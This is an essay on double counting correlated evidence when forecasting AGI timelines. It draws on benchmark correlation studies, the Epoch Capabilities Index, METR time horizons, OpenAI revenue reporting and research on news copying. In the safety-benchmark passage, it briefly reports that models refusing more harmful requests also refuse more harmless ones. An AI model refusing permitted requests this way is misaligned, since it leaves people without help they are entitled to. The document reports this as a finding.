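A small correlation can matter a lot when there are many signals, because it applies to every pair of them. Political scientists face this problem in process tracing, a method of testing explanations of a single historical case against documents and interviews. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a researcher with twelve pieces of evidence about why a country's democracy broke down. Nine suggest that elites helped an authoritarian leader into power, and three suggest that weak institutions failed to stop him.

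López and colleagues turn these counts into a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio for a whole body of evidence. They write θ for the share of pieces favouring the elite explanation among all the evidence the researcher could have found. θ is above one half if that explanation is right, and one half or less if the rival is right. Neither explanation gives an exact value for θ, so López and colleagues average over all the values each one allows. The chance of finding exactly nine favourable pieces out of twelve is 0.147 under the elite explanation and 0.0071 under the rival. The Bayes factor is 20.67, just above the value of 20 that many statisticians regard as strong evidence.

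That calculation treats each piece of evidence as an independent toss of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. But several pieces may come from one interview, or one document may quote another. López and colleagues allow for this with a beta-binomial model, which first draws the coin's chance of heads at random from a beta distribution with an average of θ. A beta distribution is a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. All twelve tosses then use that same coin. If the draw is high, every toss is more likely to come up heads, so the tosses are correlated. The more widely the draws are spread, the stronger the correlation. With no spread, the coin's chance of heads is always θ and the tosses are independent.

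| Correlation between any two pieces of evidence | Bayes factor | Probability of the elite explanation, starting from 50% | Bayes factor from the design-effect shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.67 | 95% | 20.67 |
| 0.02 | 13.78 | 93% | 14.20 |
| 0.05 | 8.93 | 90% | 9.64 |
| 0.10 | 5.51 | 85% | 6.41 |
| 0.20 | 3.10 | 76% | 4.07 |
| 0.30 | 2.21 | 69% | 3.15 |

A correlation of 0.02 would be hard to notice, yet it cuts the Bayes factor by a third, from barely above the threshold of 20 to well below it. The effect on the final probability is small. Someone who started at 50% would end at 93% instead of 95%. A correlation of 0.30 has a much more serious effect. A forecaster who started at 20% would end at 36%, instead of the 84% she would have reached by assuming independence.

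The last column shows the result of dividing the counts by the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ, and then treating the evidence as independent. The error is 3% at a correlation of 0.02, but at 0.30 the Bayes factor is too high by a factor of 1.43. The effective number is therefore a good rough guide for evidence of this kind, but a poor substitute for a full calculation when the dependence is strong.

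Correlation also makes lopsided evidence less surprising. If the pool is evenly split, at least nine of twelve independent pieces will favour the elite explanation 7.3% of the time. This rises to 17.3% at a correlation of 0.10 and 29.3% at 0.30.

The correlations in the table are assumed, since a researcher with a single case has no obvious way to measure them. The Bayes factor also depends on the weights given to the possible values of θ. With independent evidence, the same nine-to-three split gives Bayes factors from 7.35 to 253 under different weights.

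### Correlation across models is a different quantity

All these calculations require the correlation between the errors that remain once the hypothesis is fixed. A forecaster will more easily find the correlation between benchmark scores across many models, which measures whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. Using that correlation in the formula can make the update too small or too large.

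Suppose a model's score on each of two tests equals its general capability plus an independent error with variance 1. The correlation between the scores then depends only on how much capability varies among the models being compared. If capability has variance c, the correlation is c ÷ (c + 1).

Capability varies widely among all the models released over five years, and if its variance is 9, the two tests have a correlation of 0.9. It hardly varies among the ten leading models of a single year, so if its variance there is 0.1, the correlation between the same tests is only 0.09.

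The timeline question concerns how capable this year's best model might have turned out to be if AGI arrives by 2035, and how capable if it arrives later. Suppose the model's capability would average 12 in the first case and 10 in the second, with a variance of 1 around each average because a training run can go better or worse than expected. The correlation given the hypothesis is then 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5.

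Now the best model scores 12 on both tests. Either score alone would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. The table shows the probability that a forecaster who started at 20% would reach under each of the three correlations.

| Group | Correlation | Effective number of signals | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models from five years | 0.9 | 1.05 | 42% |
| Ten leading models from one year | 0.09 | 1.83 | 61% |
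| Possible versions of this year's best model, given the hypothesis | 0.5 | 1.33 | 49% |

Only the last row is correct. She would treat the second score as almost worthless if she used the high correlation across five years of models, and as almost independent if she used the low correlation among the leading models.

Nobody can measure the correlation in the last row directly, because that would require many alternative histories in which AGI arrived by 2035. The forecaster has to judge how widely this year's capability could vary under each hypothesis, compared with how noisy the tests are. Scores across many models help her estimate the noise, since they indicate how often a test ranks models differently from other tests. Her estimate of the variation depends on her view of how AI develops. Most views of when AGI will arrive leave a lot of room for this year's best model to be better or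 worse than expected. Under those views, if the tests are fairly accurate, the correlation given the hypothesis will be high, and a tenth benchmark will add little to the first few.

### When the dependence is unknown

Often the forecaster can't tell how closely two signals are related, and may not be able to work it out from the signals themselves. Bara gives the example of two reports, each 70% reliable, that both answer yes to a question with even prior odds. If one is a copy of the other, the probability of yes is 70%. If they are independent, it is 84.5%. Someone who sees only the reports has to give the same probability in both cases, so it will be at least 7 percentage points off in one of them.

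Engineers have long faced this problem when combining readings from several sensors, and some of their methods are deliberately cautious, the best known being covariance intersection. The usual method for independent estimates adds their precisions (precision is 1 divided by the variance), so two equally good estimates give twice the precision of one. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the precisions, with weights that sum to 1. If none of the individual margins of error is too narrow, the combined margin won't be either, whatever the correlation.

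For a single quantity, this protection amounts to keeping the most precise estimate and ignoring the others, because a weighted average of precisions can't exceed the highest of them. Five equally good measurements count as one, even if they are independent. With the five signals above, the forecaster would stop at 33% even if the evidence justified 89%. Covariance intersection is more useful when the estimates have different strengths, as when one sensor is good at measuring distance and another at measuring direction.

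The cautious rule serves a similar purpose for belief functions, which represent uncertainty while allowing some belief to remain uncommitted. Combining a body of evidence with itself leaves the result unchanged, so repetition cannot inflate it. Shao and colleagues point out that both methods lose information in exchange for this protection, and they cite others that try to lose less. For example, split covariance intersection separates the part of each error known to be independent from the part whose correlation is unknown, and allows for unknown correlation only in the second part. A forecaster can do something similar with two newspaper articles by giving full weight to each one's original reporting and counting the shared wire story once.

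Cautious rules suit a vehicle that might crash if it is overconfident about its position, but a forecaster wants an accurate probability, and moving too little also makes her estimate wrong. If she can put a probability on each kind of dependence, she can average over them. Suppose she thinks Bara's two reports are equally likely to be copies or independent. Copies always agree, while independent reports that are each right 70% of the time agree only 58% of the time, so the agreement raises her probability that they are copies from 50% to 63%. Her probability of yes should be 70% if they are copies and 84.5% if they are independent. The weighted average is 75%, a little below the midpoint.

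If she has no basis for such probabilities, she can report a range. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, propose doing the calculation once for each set of likelihoods that might be correct. In one of their examples, a robot takes several readings from a single distance sensor. The sensor came from one of two factories, one of which makes more reliable sensors, and the robot can't tell which. Because all the readings come from the same sensor, the robot should do one calculation using the first factory's error rates for every reading and another using the second's.

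Suppose the forecaster is sure only that the correlation among the five signals with a likelihood ratio of 2 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The effective number of signals is then between 1.19 and 2.78, and her probability should be between 36% and 63%. Learning where the five signals came from would narrow her uncertainty much more than getting fifteen more of the same kind. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five signals to twenty would raise her probability only from 44% to 48%.

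## Benchmark records and composite indexes

In November 2025 Google released its Gemini 3 model with a table claiming the best score to date on nineteen benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham calls this statistically odd. The benchmarks are supposed to measure different things, yet models tend to improve on many of them at once.

A single model can break many benchmark records at once for several reasons. Developers train each model to beat the previous one, and extra computing power and better training methods help with most tasks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. A model that is only slightly better at everything than the previous leader will also set a record on almost every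 benchmark that still has room for improvement, so the number of records is a poor measure of the size of the advance.

### How closely benchmarks agree

One way to measure how much benchmarks repeat one another is to compare how they rank models. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for each pair in a group of benchmarks, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a test in a new subject repeats the existing ones almost as much as another test in the same subject would.

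Epoch AI gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in its summary but 15 in its description of the method. The summary also gives a correlation of 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks within a category and 0.68 for pairs across categories, while the description reverses these figures. The summary's correlations are probably the correct ones, because Epoch AI says that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

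Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The median of more than a hundred pairs is less affected by chance, but Epoch AI warns that it depends heavily on the models' release dates. Epoch's data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two models the same way, so benchmarks that span many years correlate strongly. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, which are similar enough that benchmarks can rank them differently.

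With 17 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the effective number of signals is 17 ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.73), or about 1.3. Fifteen benchmarks also give about 1.3, and even an unlimited number would provide less evidence than 1.4 independent ones.

This result is only an illustration, because the 0.73 correlation is across models from many years, not across the ways a single new model might have turned out. It is also a rank correlation, while the formula calls for an ordinary one. If test scores would be less correlated across the possible versions of one model, its records are worth more than 1.3 independent signals.

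### What the benchmarks have in common

Correlations between pairs of benchmarks don't directly show whether all benchmarks measure one shared ability or fall into separate groups. Researchers have investigated this with methods from intelligence testing, where psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. One such method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible, then finds further sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, to account for the rest.

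Burnham applied this method to the scores behind the ECI, Epoch AI's composite index. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from the five most similar models. According to his Epoch AI post, the main component accounted for about half the variation, with positive weights on all the benchmarks. Filling in scores this way may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

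The next component was barely larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of working independently on a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. When Burnham showed it to a colleague, they replied, "it's Claude". The five highest-ranked models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

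Krakauer found a much stronger main component. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five benchmarks in his main analysis. The main component accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores. When he subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, the share fell to 77%. Improvement over time therefore explains some of the agreement between benchmarks, but not most of it.

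Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed four of the benchmarks. The main component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% for models from September 2024 onwards. He interprets the fall as growing specialisation, after developers began training models to reason at length. But the three groups contain only eight, seven and four models, and he describes such results as provisional. Some models were also close to the maximum score on the older tests, which can weaken correlations even without specialisation. When he instead added models one at a time in order of release, the share stayed above 90%.

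He also looks for specialisation in the scores that remain after removing the main component. Their average correlation is −0.24, which he takes as a sign that general ability masks separate groups of skills. However, subtracting a shared average from five scores produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if the rest is noise. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond, which both require multi-step reasoning, still have a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (writing short programs) have a correlation of 0.53.

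Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, they analysed Artificial Analysis scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks, using principal axis factoring, which separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. A single factor accounted for 75% of the total variation, and every benchmark was closely related to it.

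These shares can be converted into effective numbers of independent signals. If every pair of k benchmarks has correlation ρ, the main component's share is [1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k, which is 1 divided by the effective number. A share of one half therefore corresponds to two independent signals. For principal axis factoring, a share of 75% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.75, which goes into the usual formula for the effective number.

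| Study | Sample | Share of variation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks created since 2023, models with at least 8 scores | About 50% | About 2 |
| Krakauer | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 90% | 1.1 |
| Krakauer, release-date trend removed | 5 benchmarks, 19 models | 77% | 1.3 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 benchmarks, 156 models | 75% | 1.3 |

Like the earlier 1.3, these numbers describe differences between existing models, so they can't be used directly to decide how much to update. The models also may not be independent. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and noted that many are modified, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting each version as a separate model makes the results look more precise than they are, so research on correlated benchmarks can itself involve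 correlation neglect. Hardy and colleagues concluded that the scores reflect one general ability plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

A strong general factor can hide differences between individual tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, which left 48 to analyse. They grouped these by what each is supposed to measure and compared how they ranked the models. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as tests within either group agreed with each other. Of the capability groups, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

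The safety benchmarks were much less correlated with one another. Two tests of bias, or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, often had correlations near or below zero. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which lowered their scores on tests of over-refusal. A developer's safety results may therefore provide more independent pieces of evidence than its capability results, although safety scores are usually less relevant to when AGI will arrive.

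Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, tended to rank models similarly even if they tested different things. In a joint analysis, a shared format predicted similarity about twice as strongly as a shared subject. This matters for double counting because a grader's mistakes can affect several benchmarks at once, regardless of the truth about AGI. But the study covered only tasks that a model answers in a single turn, so it provides little evidence about the long computer tasks on which Claude models stood out in Burnham's analysis.

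### One deep ability or many separate ones

Benchmark scores could move together for either of two reasons, and they look much the same in both cases. In his Epoch AI post, Burnham describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and a "contingent" world, in which models have many separate abilities. Developers in the contingent world have to work on each ability separately, but they improve all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

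AI has resembled both worlds at different times. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

In a deep world, where one underlying ability drives most benchmark scores, a few accurate tests would reveal most of what there is to know about a new model, and a forecaster could use them to predict its other records. She should update only once for all the records, but that update could be large, because the same ability would also help with untested tasks, including many that AGI would need to do.

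In a contingent world, each record adds more information, since the developer could have succeeded at mathematics and failed at coding. But a record in mathematics is weaker evidence about untested tasks. The records also still share a cause, because one company's money and staff produced them all.

An example with invented figures shows the effect of this common cause. Suppose a developer attempts nineteen records, each through a separate project. Each project has a 95% chance of success if the developer's overall effort is strong and a 70% chance if it is ordinary. Suppose a strong effort is 60% likely if AGI arrives by 2035 and 40% likely if it arrives later. One record then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85 ÷ 0.80, or 1.06. If all nineteen projects succeed, a forecaster who treats them as independent gets a joint ratio of 3.2 and raises her probability of AGI by 2035 from 20% to 44%. The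 correct ratio is just under 1.5, which raises it to only 27%. This ratio can't exceed 60 ÷ 40, the ratio for a strong effort itself, just as the neighbours' calls could not count for more than the burglar alarm. The nineteen records still provide as much evidence as between six and seven independent ones, far more than they would if one ability lay behind them all.

Burnham regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and other work that models do independently, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to the large sums developers spend on training data for particular industries, but notes that training on this data could also improve other abilities.

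A better test would be to give models an unusual task and see whether general capability predicts their scores. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models fail them, which would make models look more uneven than they are.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this with puzzles and card games that psychologists use to test people. The average score on their three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, but one component, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. Neither figure is precise, because the study covered just ten models. Still, the results suggest that both explanations are partly right, and that a record on an unfamiliar kind of test deserves more attention than another record in coding or mathematics.

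### Which results developers publish

A developer can run many tests and put only the best results in its launch table. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick scores this way. Even if every published score is accurate, the selection changes how much evidence the table provides.

Suppose a new model has a 60% chance of setting a record on any given test if it is a major advance, and a 40% chance if it is a minor one. For simplicity, assume the tests are independent in each case. If the developer names ten tests in advance and the model sets a record on all of them, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. Suppose instead the developer runs twenty tests and publishes only the ten best results. The table will show ten records whenever the model sets at least ten, which happens 87% of the time for a major advance and 24% of the time for a minor one.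 The likelihood ratio is then 3.6, although the two tables look identical.

A reader usually doesn't know how many tests the developer ran, but she can look for benchmarks that were in its previous launch table and are missing from the new one. She can also give more weight to evaluators who publish their results regardless of the outcome. Epoch AI reduces the problem in the ECI by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

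A developer can train a model specifically to do well on a popular benchmark, and the model will then do well even if the testing is independent. Epoch AI sees some evidence that such training is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download. If several benchmarks contain similar questions, it can raise the model's scores on all of them without making the model more useful elsewhere.

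### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

To turn benchmark scores into a single number for each model, the ECI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, 0.21 compared with 0.08.

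| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A single rise in capability from 140 to 150 would therefore produce two large gains, and possibly two records. A forecaster who counted them separately would count the same ten-point rise twice.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is. The calculation does not use a model's release date, developer or training compute.

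The ECI is calculated only from benchmark scores, so a forecaster who knew all the scores and the method could calculate it herself. Its conditional likelihood ratio would then be 1, and updating on it after updating on the scores would count them twice. The same is true of Epoch AI's separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, which use subsets of the same benchmarks. The cybersecurity index is different because it includes tests that the general ECI does not.

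In practice a forecaster will know only some of the scores, and she can learn something about the others from the ECI. She can also use it to correct how she weighted the scores she knew. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, a score near 50% on ARC-AGI would provide about seven times as much information about capability as one on WeirdML, because information rises with the square of the slope of score against capability. If she had given the two tests equal weight, she should revise her original update rather than add a second one.

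ECI scores are uncertain. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by scoring 162.5 to its 161.7, but Epoch AI gave Fable 5's score a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the method assumes that a model's deviations from its expected scores on different tests are independent. That assumption is doubtful for Claude models, which tend to do better than expected on several related tests at once.

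*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern, found with an earlier version of the method using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Both this analysis and Burnham's used Epoch AI's collection of scores, so they are not independent findings.

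### The index and METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. The ECI predicts time horizon well, even though it seems quite different from a score on a mathematics test.

Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to fit a straight line relating estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest to test it. The R², the share of variation the prediction accounts for, was 0.85. They then tried predicting the time horizon from one benchmark at a time. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 had enough models in common with METR's data, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average.

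So a forecaster who has updated on a model's ECI should already expect roughly the right time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the ECI interval for Claude Fable 5 alone covers horizons that differ by a factor of 2.4, before allowing for error in the fitted line. A measured horizon within that range would usually have a conditional likelihood ratio close to 1. A horizon far outside it would be new evidence, perhaps about the model's ability to keep working on a long task without losing track.

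The R² of 0.85 probably overstates how well the index predicts differences between models released at about the same time, because the comparison spans several years in which both capability and time horizons rose steeply. The difference between a new model's measured and predicted horizon may therefore be more informative than the high R² suggests.

Forecasters can also double count trends in the two measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and calls this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. The match is loose, and both measures follow many of the same leading models, so it is not evidence of two separate accelerations. METR's result does make it less likely that the apparent speedup came from a flaw in the ECI's benchmarks. That should matter most to a forecaster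 who doubted the ECI trend, and very little if they had already accepted it.

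## Revenue figures and press coverage

GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 but did not increase OpenAI's sales. In early December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown for two months, and the Hindustan Times ran the same story as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The Journal's sources blamed much of this on the new model's "lackluster debut". A forecaster could not have predicted this from the ARC-AGI-3 scores, so revenue can provide evidence missing from benchmarks. But many things besides capability affect revenue, and most people learn about it from news articles that repeat one another.

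### From capability to sales

A new model earns money only after the developer releases it and customers decide to pay for it. How long this takes depends on how they pay. A programmer who pays by the amount of text processed can switch to the new model on launch day, which changes the developer's revenue at once. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee before and after the launch, so a better model raises subscription revenue only if it attracts new subscribers, persuades existing ones to take a more expensive plan, or stops some from leaving. A large company may spend months testing the model and negotiating a contract. The Journal wrote that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, so part of the effect on revenue came within weeks.

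If developers moved a quarter of their use from Sol to Astra and their total use stayed the same, Astra's higher price would also raise OpenAI's income from them by 37.5%. That rise would still be informative if Sol remained on sale, because it would show that some customers thought Astra was worth the extra money.

Computing capacity limits how much a developer can sell. A developer that runs short of chips has to ration its models, so its sales can level off while demand is still growing. Sales can then jump when a new data centre opens, even if no model has improved. OpenAI also started selling advertising in ChatGPT during 2026, and by December this brought in an annualized $3 billion. Safety decisions also affect sales. In late September OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue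 Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026).

Customers can also move between developers. The Journal described Anthropic as having raced ahead in the market for coding and productivity tools. If OpenAI's sales stalled because customers preferred Claude, that hardly affects when AGI will arrive. The combined revenue of the leading developers is therefore better evidence for a timeline than any one developer's revenue.

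A revenue figure partly reflects how useful customers find a model in their own work, which no benchmark measures. A benchmark scores answers to a well-defined task, while customers have to fit the model into the way they already work, check its mistakes and decide each month whether to keep paying. This evidence is especially relevant to a forecaster who defines AGI by the paid work it can do.

Even so, sales are partly predictable from capability, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has linked developers' revenue to the ECI. A forecaster who already knows a model's scores should update only on what the sales figures add. Suppose, with invented figures, that after seeing Astra's scores she gives rapid sales growth a 70% chance if AGI arrives by 2035 and 60% if it arrives later. The growth has a conditional likelihood ratio of about 1.17. If the scores had left her at 20% for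 AGI by 2035, she should move to 23%.

### OpenAI's reported run rate

Annualized revenue, or run rate, projects a year's revenue from a shorter period, often by multiplying one month's revenue by 12. According to the Journal, OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. A customer who spends $10,000 trying out Astra for a month and never uses it again could therefore add $120,000 to the run rate.

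In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's run rate was more than $40 billion, about double its level at the end of 2025. On 29 September *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios exclusive, put it at almost $70 billion. Its unnamed sources said that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and that sales to businesses had more than doubled.

Other outlets soon repeated the story. Reuters summarised it in an article that CNA published as *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70 billion, Axios reports*. PYMNTS summarised it for American readers, Teleborsa's *OpenAI, rumors* (2026) for Italian readers, and Boursorama's *Les revenus récurrents annuels d'OpenAI frôlent les 70 milliards de dollars* for French readers. All of them credited Axios, so a reader who saw all five articles had seen only one report.

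Repetition can also introduce errors. Axios wrote that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the third quarter than it added in all of 2025. Boursorama kept that meaning, but Teleborsa turned the claim about growth into one about total revenue, writing that OpenAI had generated more consumer revenue in the quarter than in all of 2025. A reader who compared the Axios and Teleborsa versions might think they were two separate facts.

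CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* shows that Reuters found its own source later that day. This was some new evidence that Axios had not misunderstood its sources. But Reuters' source gave the same figures, and might have seen the same information as the people who spoke to Axios.

On 8 October, it emerged that the Financial Times had obtained documents OpenAI shared with its backers, which put its run rate at close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026), published the same day, attributed the difference to accounting. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense,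 while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. The previously reported $70 billion came from information given to investors who wanted to compare the two companies using Anthropic's method. Reuters' source had therefore supported a figure already circulating among investors, without revealing that it didn't follow OpenAI's usual accounting.

The missing $20 billion came from a difference in accounting, not from lost customers or a missed sales target. A forecaster who had taken $70 billion as OpenAI's own revenue should lower her estimate of that revenue, but she has less reason to change her view of how fast it is growing. The August figure of $40 billion also used Anthropic's method, according to the Financial Times report as relayed by Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, so the like-for-like comparison is with $70 billion. Comparing it with October's $50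 billion mixes two methods, as many outlets did with Astra's and Sol's scores from different harnesses, and makes revenue appear to have grown by only 25%.

None of these reports breaks revenue down by model, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from Astra. The August figure cannot include any Astra sales, because the model launched on 3 September. By then, 64 of the third quarter's 92 days had passed, so most of that quarter's revenue came from earlier models. However, a run rate gives more weight to recent usage, and the surge the Journal described suggests that Astra contributed to the September figure.

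The Journal's December story put the run rate at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion. GPT-6.2 came out only in November, so its poor reception cannot explain any weakness in October.

This story spread the same way as the September one. The Guardian cited the Journal, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026) cited the Guardian. The Journal's story was new evidence, though a reader who remembered October might have dismissed it as a repeat because it again put OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion and described a shortfall. October's shortfall came from a change of accounting method, while December's came from sales that OpenAI had expected and did not make.

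| First reported (2026) | Run rate | First published by | Accounting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Over $40 billion | Bloomberg | Anthropic's, according to the Financial Times |
| 29 September | Almost $70 billion | Axios | Anthropic's |
| 8 October | Close to $50 billion, end of September | Financial Times | OpenAI's |
| Early December | $50 billion, end of November | Wall Street Journal | OpenAI's |

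### Copying between news outlets

*The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2019) measures how common this kind of repetition is. It uses an algorithm to group articles about the same event and trace which outlet published first. The data cover everything that French news media put online in 2013, including newspapers, broadcasters, online-only outlets and a news agency. A quarter of the stories were reproduced by another outlet in under four minutes, which leaves little time to check anything.

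In a working-paper version, Cagé and colleagues found that only 33% of the online content was original. In an early abstract, they added that outlets copied word for word and hardly ever named their source. The repeats of the Axios story were easy to recognise because they named theirs. When an article doesn't, a reader may have to compare wording and publication times to find out where it came from.

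The 33% measures original text, which is different from independent evidence. Two reporters who each rewrite the same press release produce original text but rely on one source. However, readers favour the outlets that do their own reporting. According to *The Production of Information in an Online World* (2017), an earlier version of the study, original content made up 57.8% of what people read. Counting articles therefore exaggerates how much copied text a typical reader sees. The study covered French news of every kind, so the proportions for AI news in 2026 could be quite different.

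### How investors react to old news

Share prices can show how people respond to repeated news when money is at stake. If investors mistake old news for new, the price should move when the news reappears, then move back as they realize their mistake. If the repeated story contained something investors had missed, the price should stay at its new level.

Tetlock (2011), in *All the News That's Fit to Reprint*, measured how stale each story was by comparing its text with that of the previous ten stories about the same company. Share prices reacted less to stale stories than to fresh ones, so investors recognised much of the repetition. But the price move on a day of stale news tended to reverse over the following week. The reversal was larger for shares that individual investors traded heavily, and these investors traded more aggressively on stale news than on fresh news.

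Some kinds of repetition are harder to recognise than others. Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, distinguished reprints, which mostly repeat one earlier article, from recombinations, which combine old facts from several articles. They showed 41 finance professionals headlines about an invented company, mixed with real headlines about other firms. One headline reported the company's good quarterly earnings and another trouble in its design business. A later headline that mentioned both was a recombination.

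The participants had ten seconds to rate how new each headline was on a scale from 1 to 7. New headlines averaged 4.52, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61. Fedyk and Hodson had made sure that reprints and recombinations contained the same proportion of old words, but 72% of those who finished still rated recombinations higher on average. The gap of 0.42 points is modest and the sample small, but the participants worked in finance and could win $90 for accuracy.

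Fedyk and Hodson then looked for the same effect in share prices, using 17 million articles that appeared on Bloomberg terminals from 2000 to 2014. They counted an article as old if at least 60% of its distinct words had appeared in the five most similar articles about the same company from the previous three days. About 70% of articles were old by this standard, and roughly a quarter of those were recombinations.

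When a further 10% of a company's stories on a given day were old, its share price moved 0.08 percentage points less on the next trading day. When 10% of its stories were recombinations instead of reprints, the price moved 0.13 points more. This extra movement tended to reverse over the following week, which is evidence against the idea that recombinations help investors by connecting facts they had overlooked. Investors reacted less to old news in general over the years, but their extra reaction to recombinations grew from almost nothing in 2001 to 0.18 points in 2014. The published version, *When can the market identify old news?* (Fedyk and Hodson, 2023), reports in its abstract that the effect holds for news of different tone and ambiguity.

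An article that puts Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, its ECI value and OpenAI's run rate side by side is a recombination in this sense. Even a reader who has already updated on all three may see it as a new development.

*Investor Inattention and the Market Impact of Summary Statistics* (Gilbert, Kogan and colleagues, 2012) studied the US Leading Economic Index, an almost pure recombination of existing numbers. The index combines ten monthly indicators, such as building permits and unemployment claims, to help predict recessions. Seven of the ten are public at least a day before each release, and the index's publisher estimates the other three with a simple published method, so anyone can calculate the index in advance.

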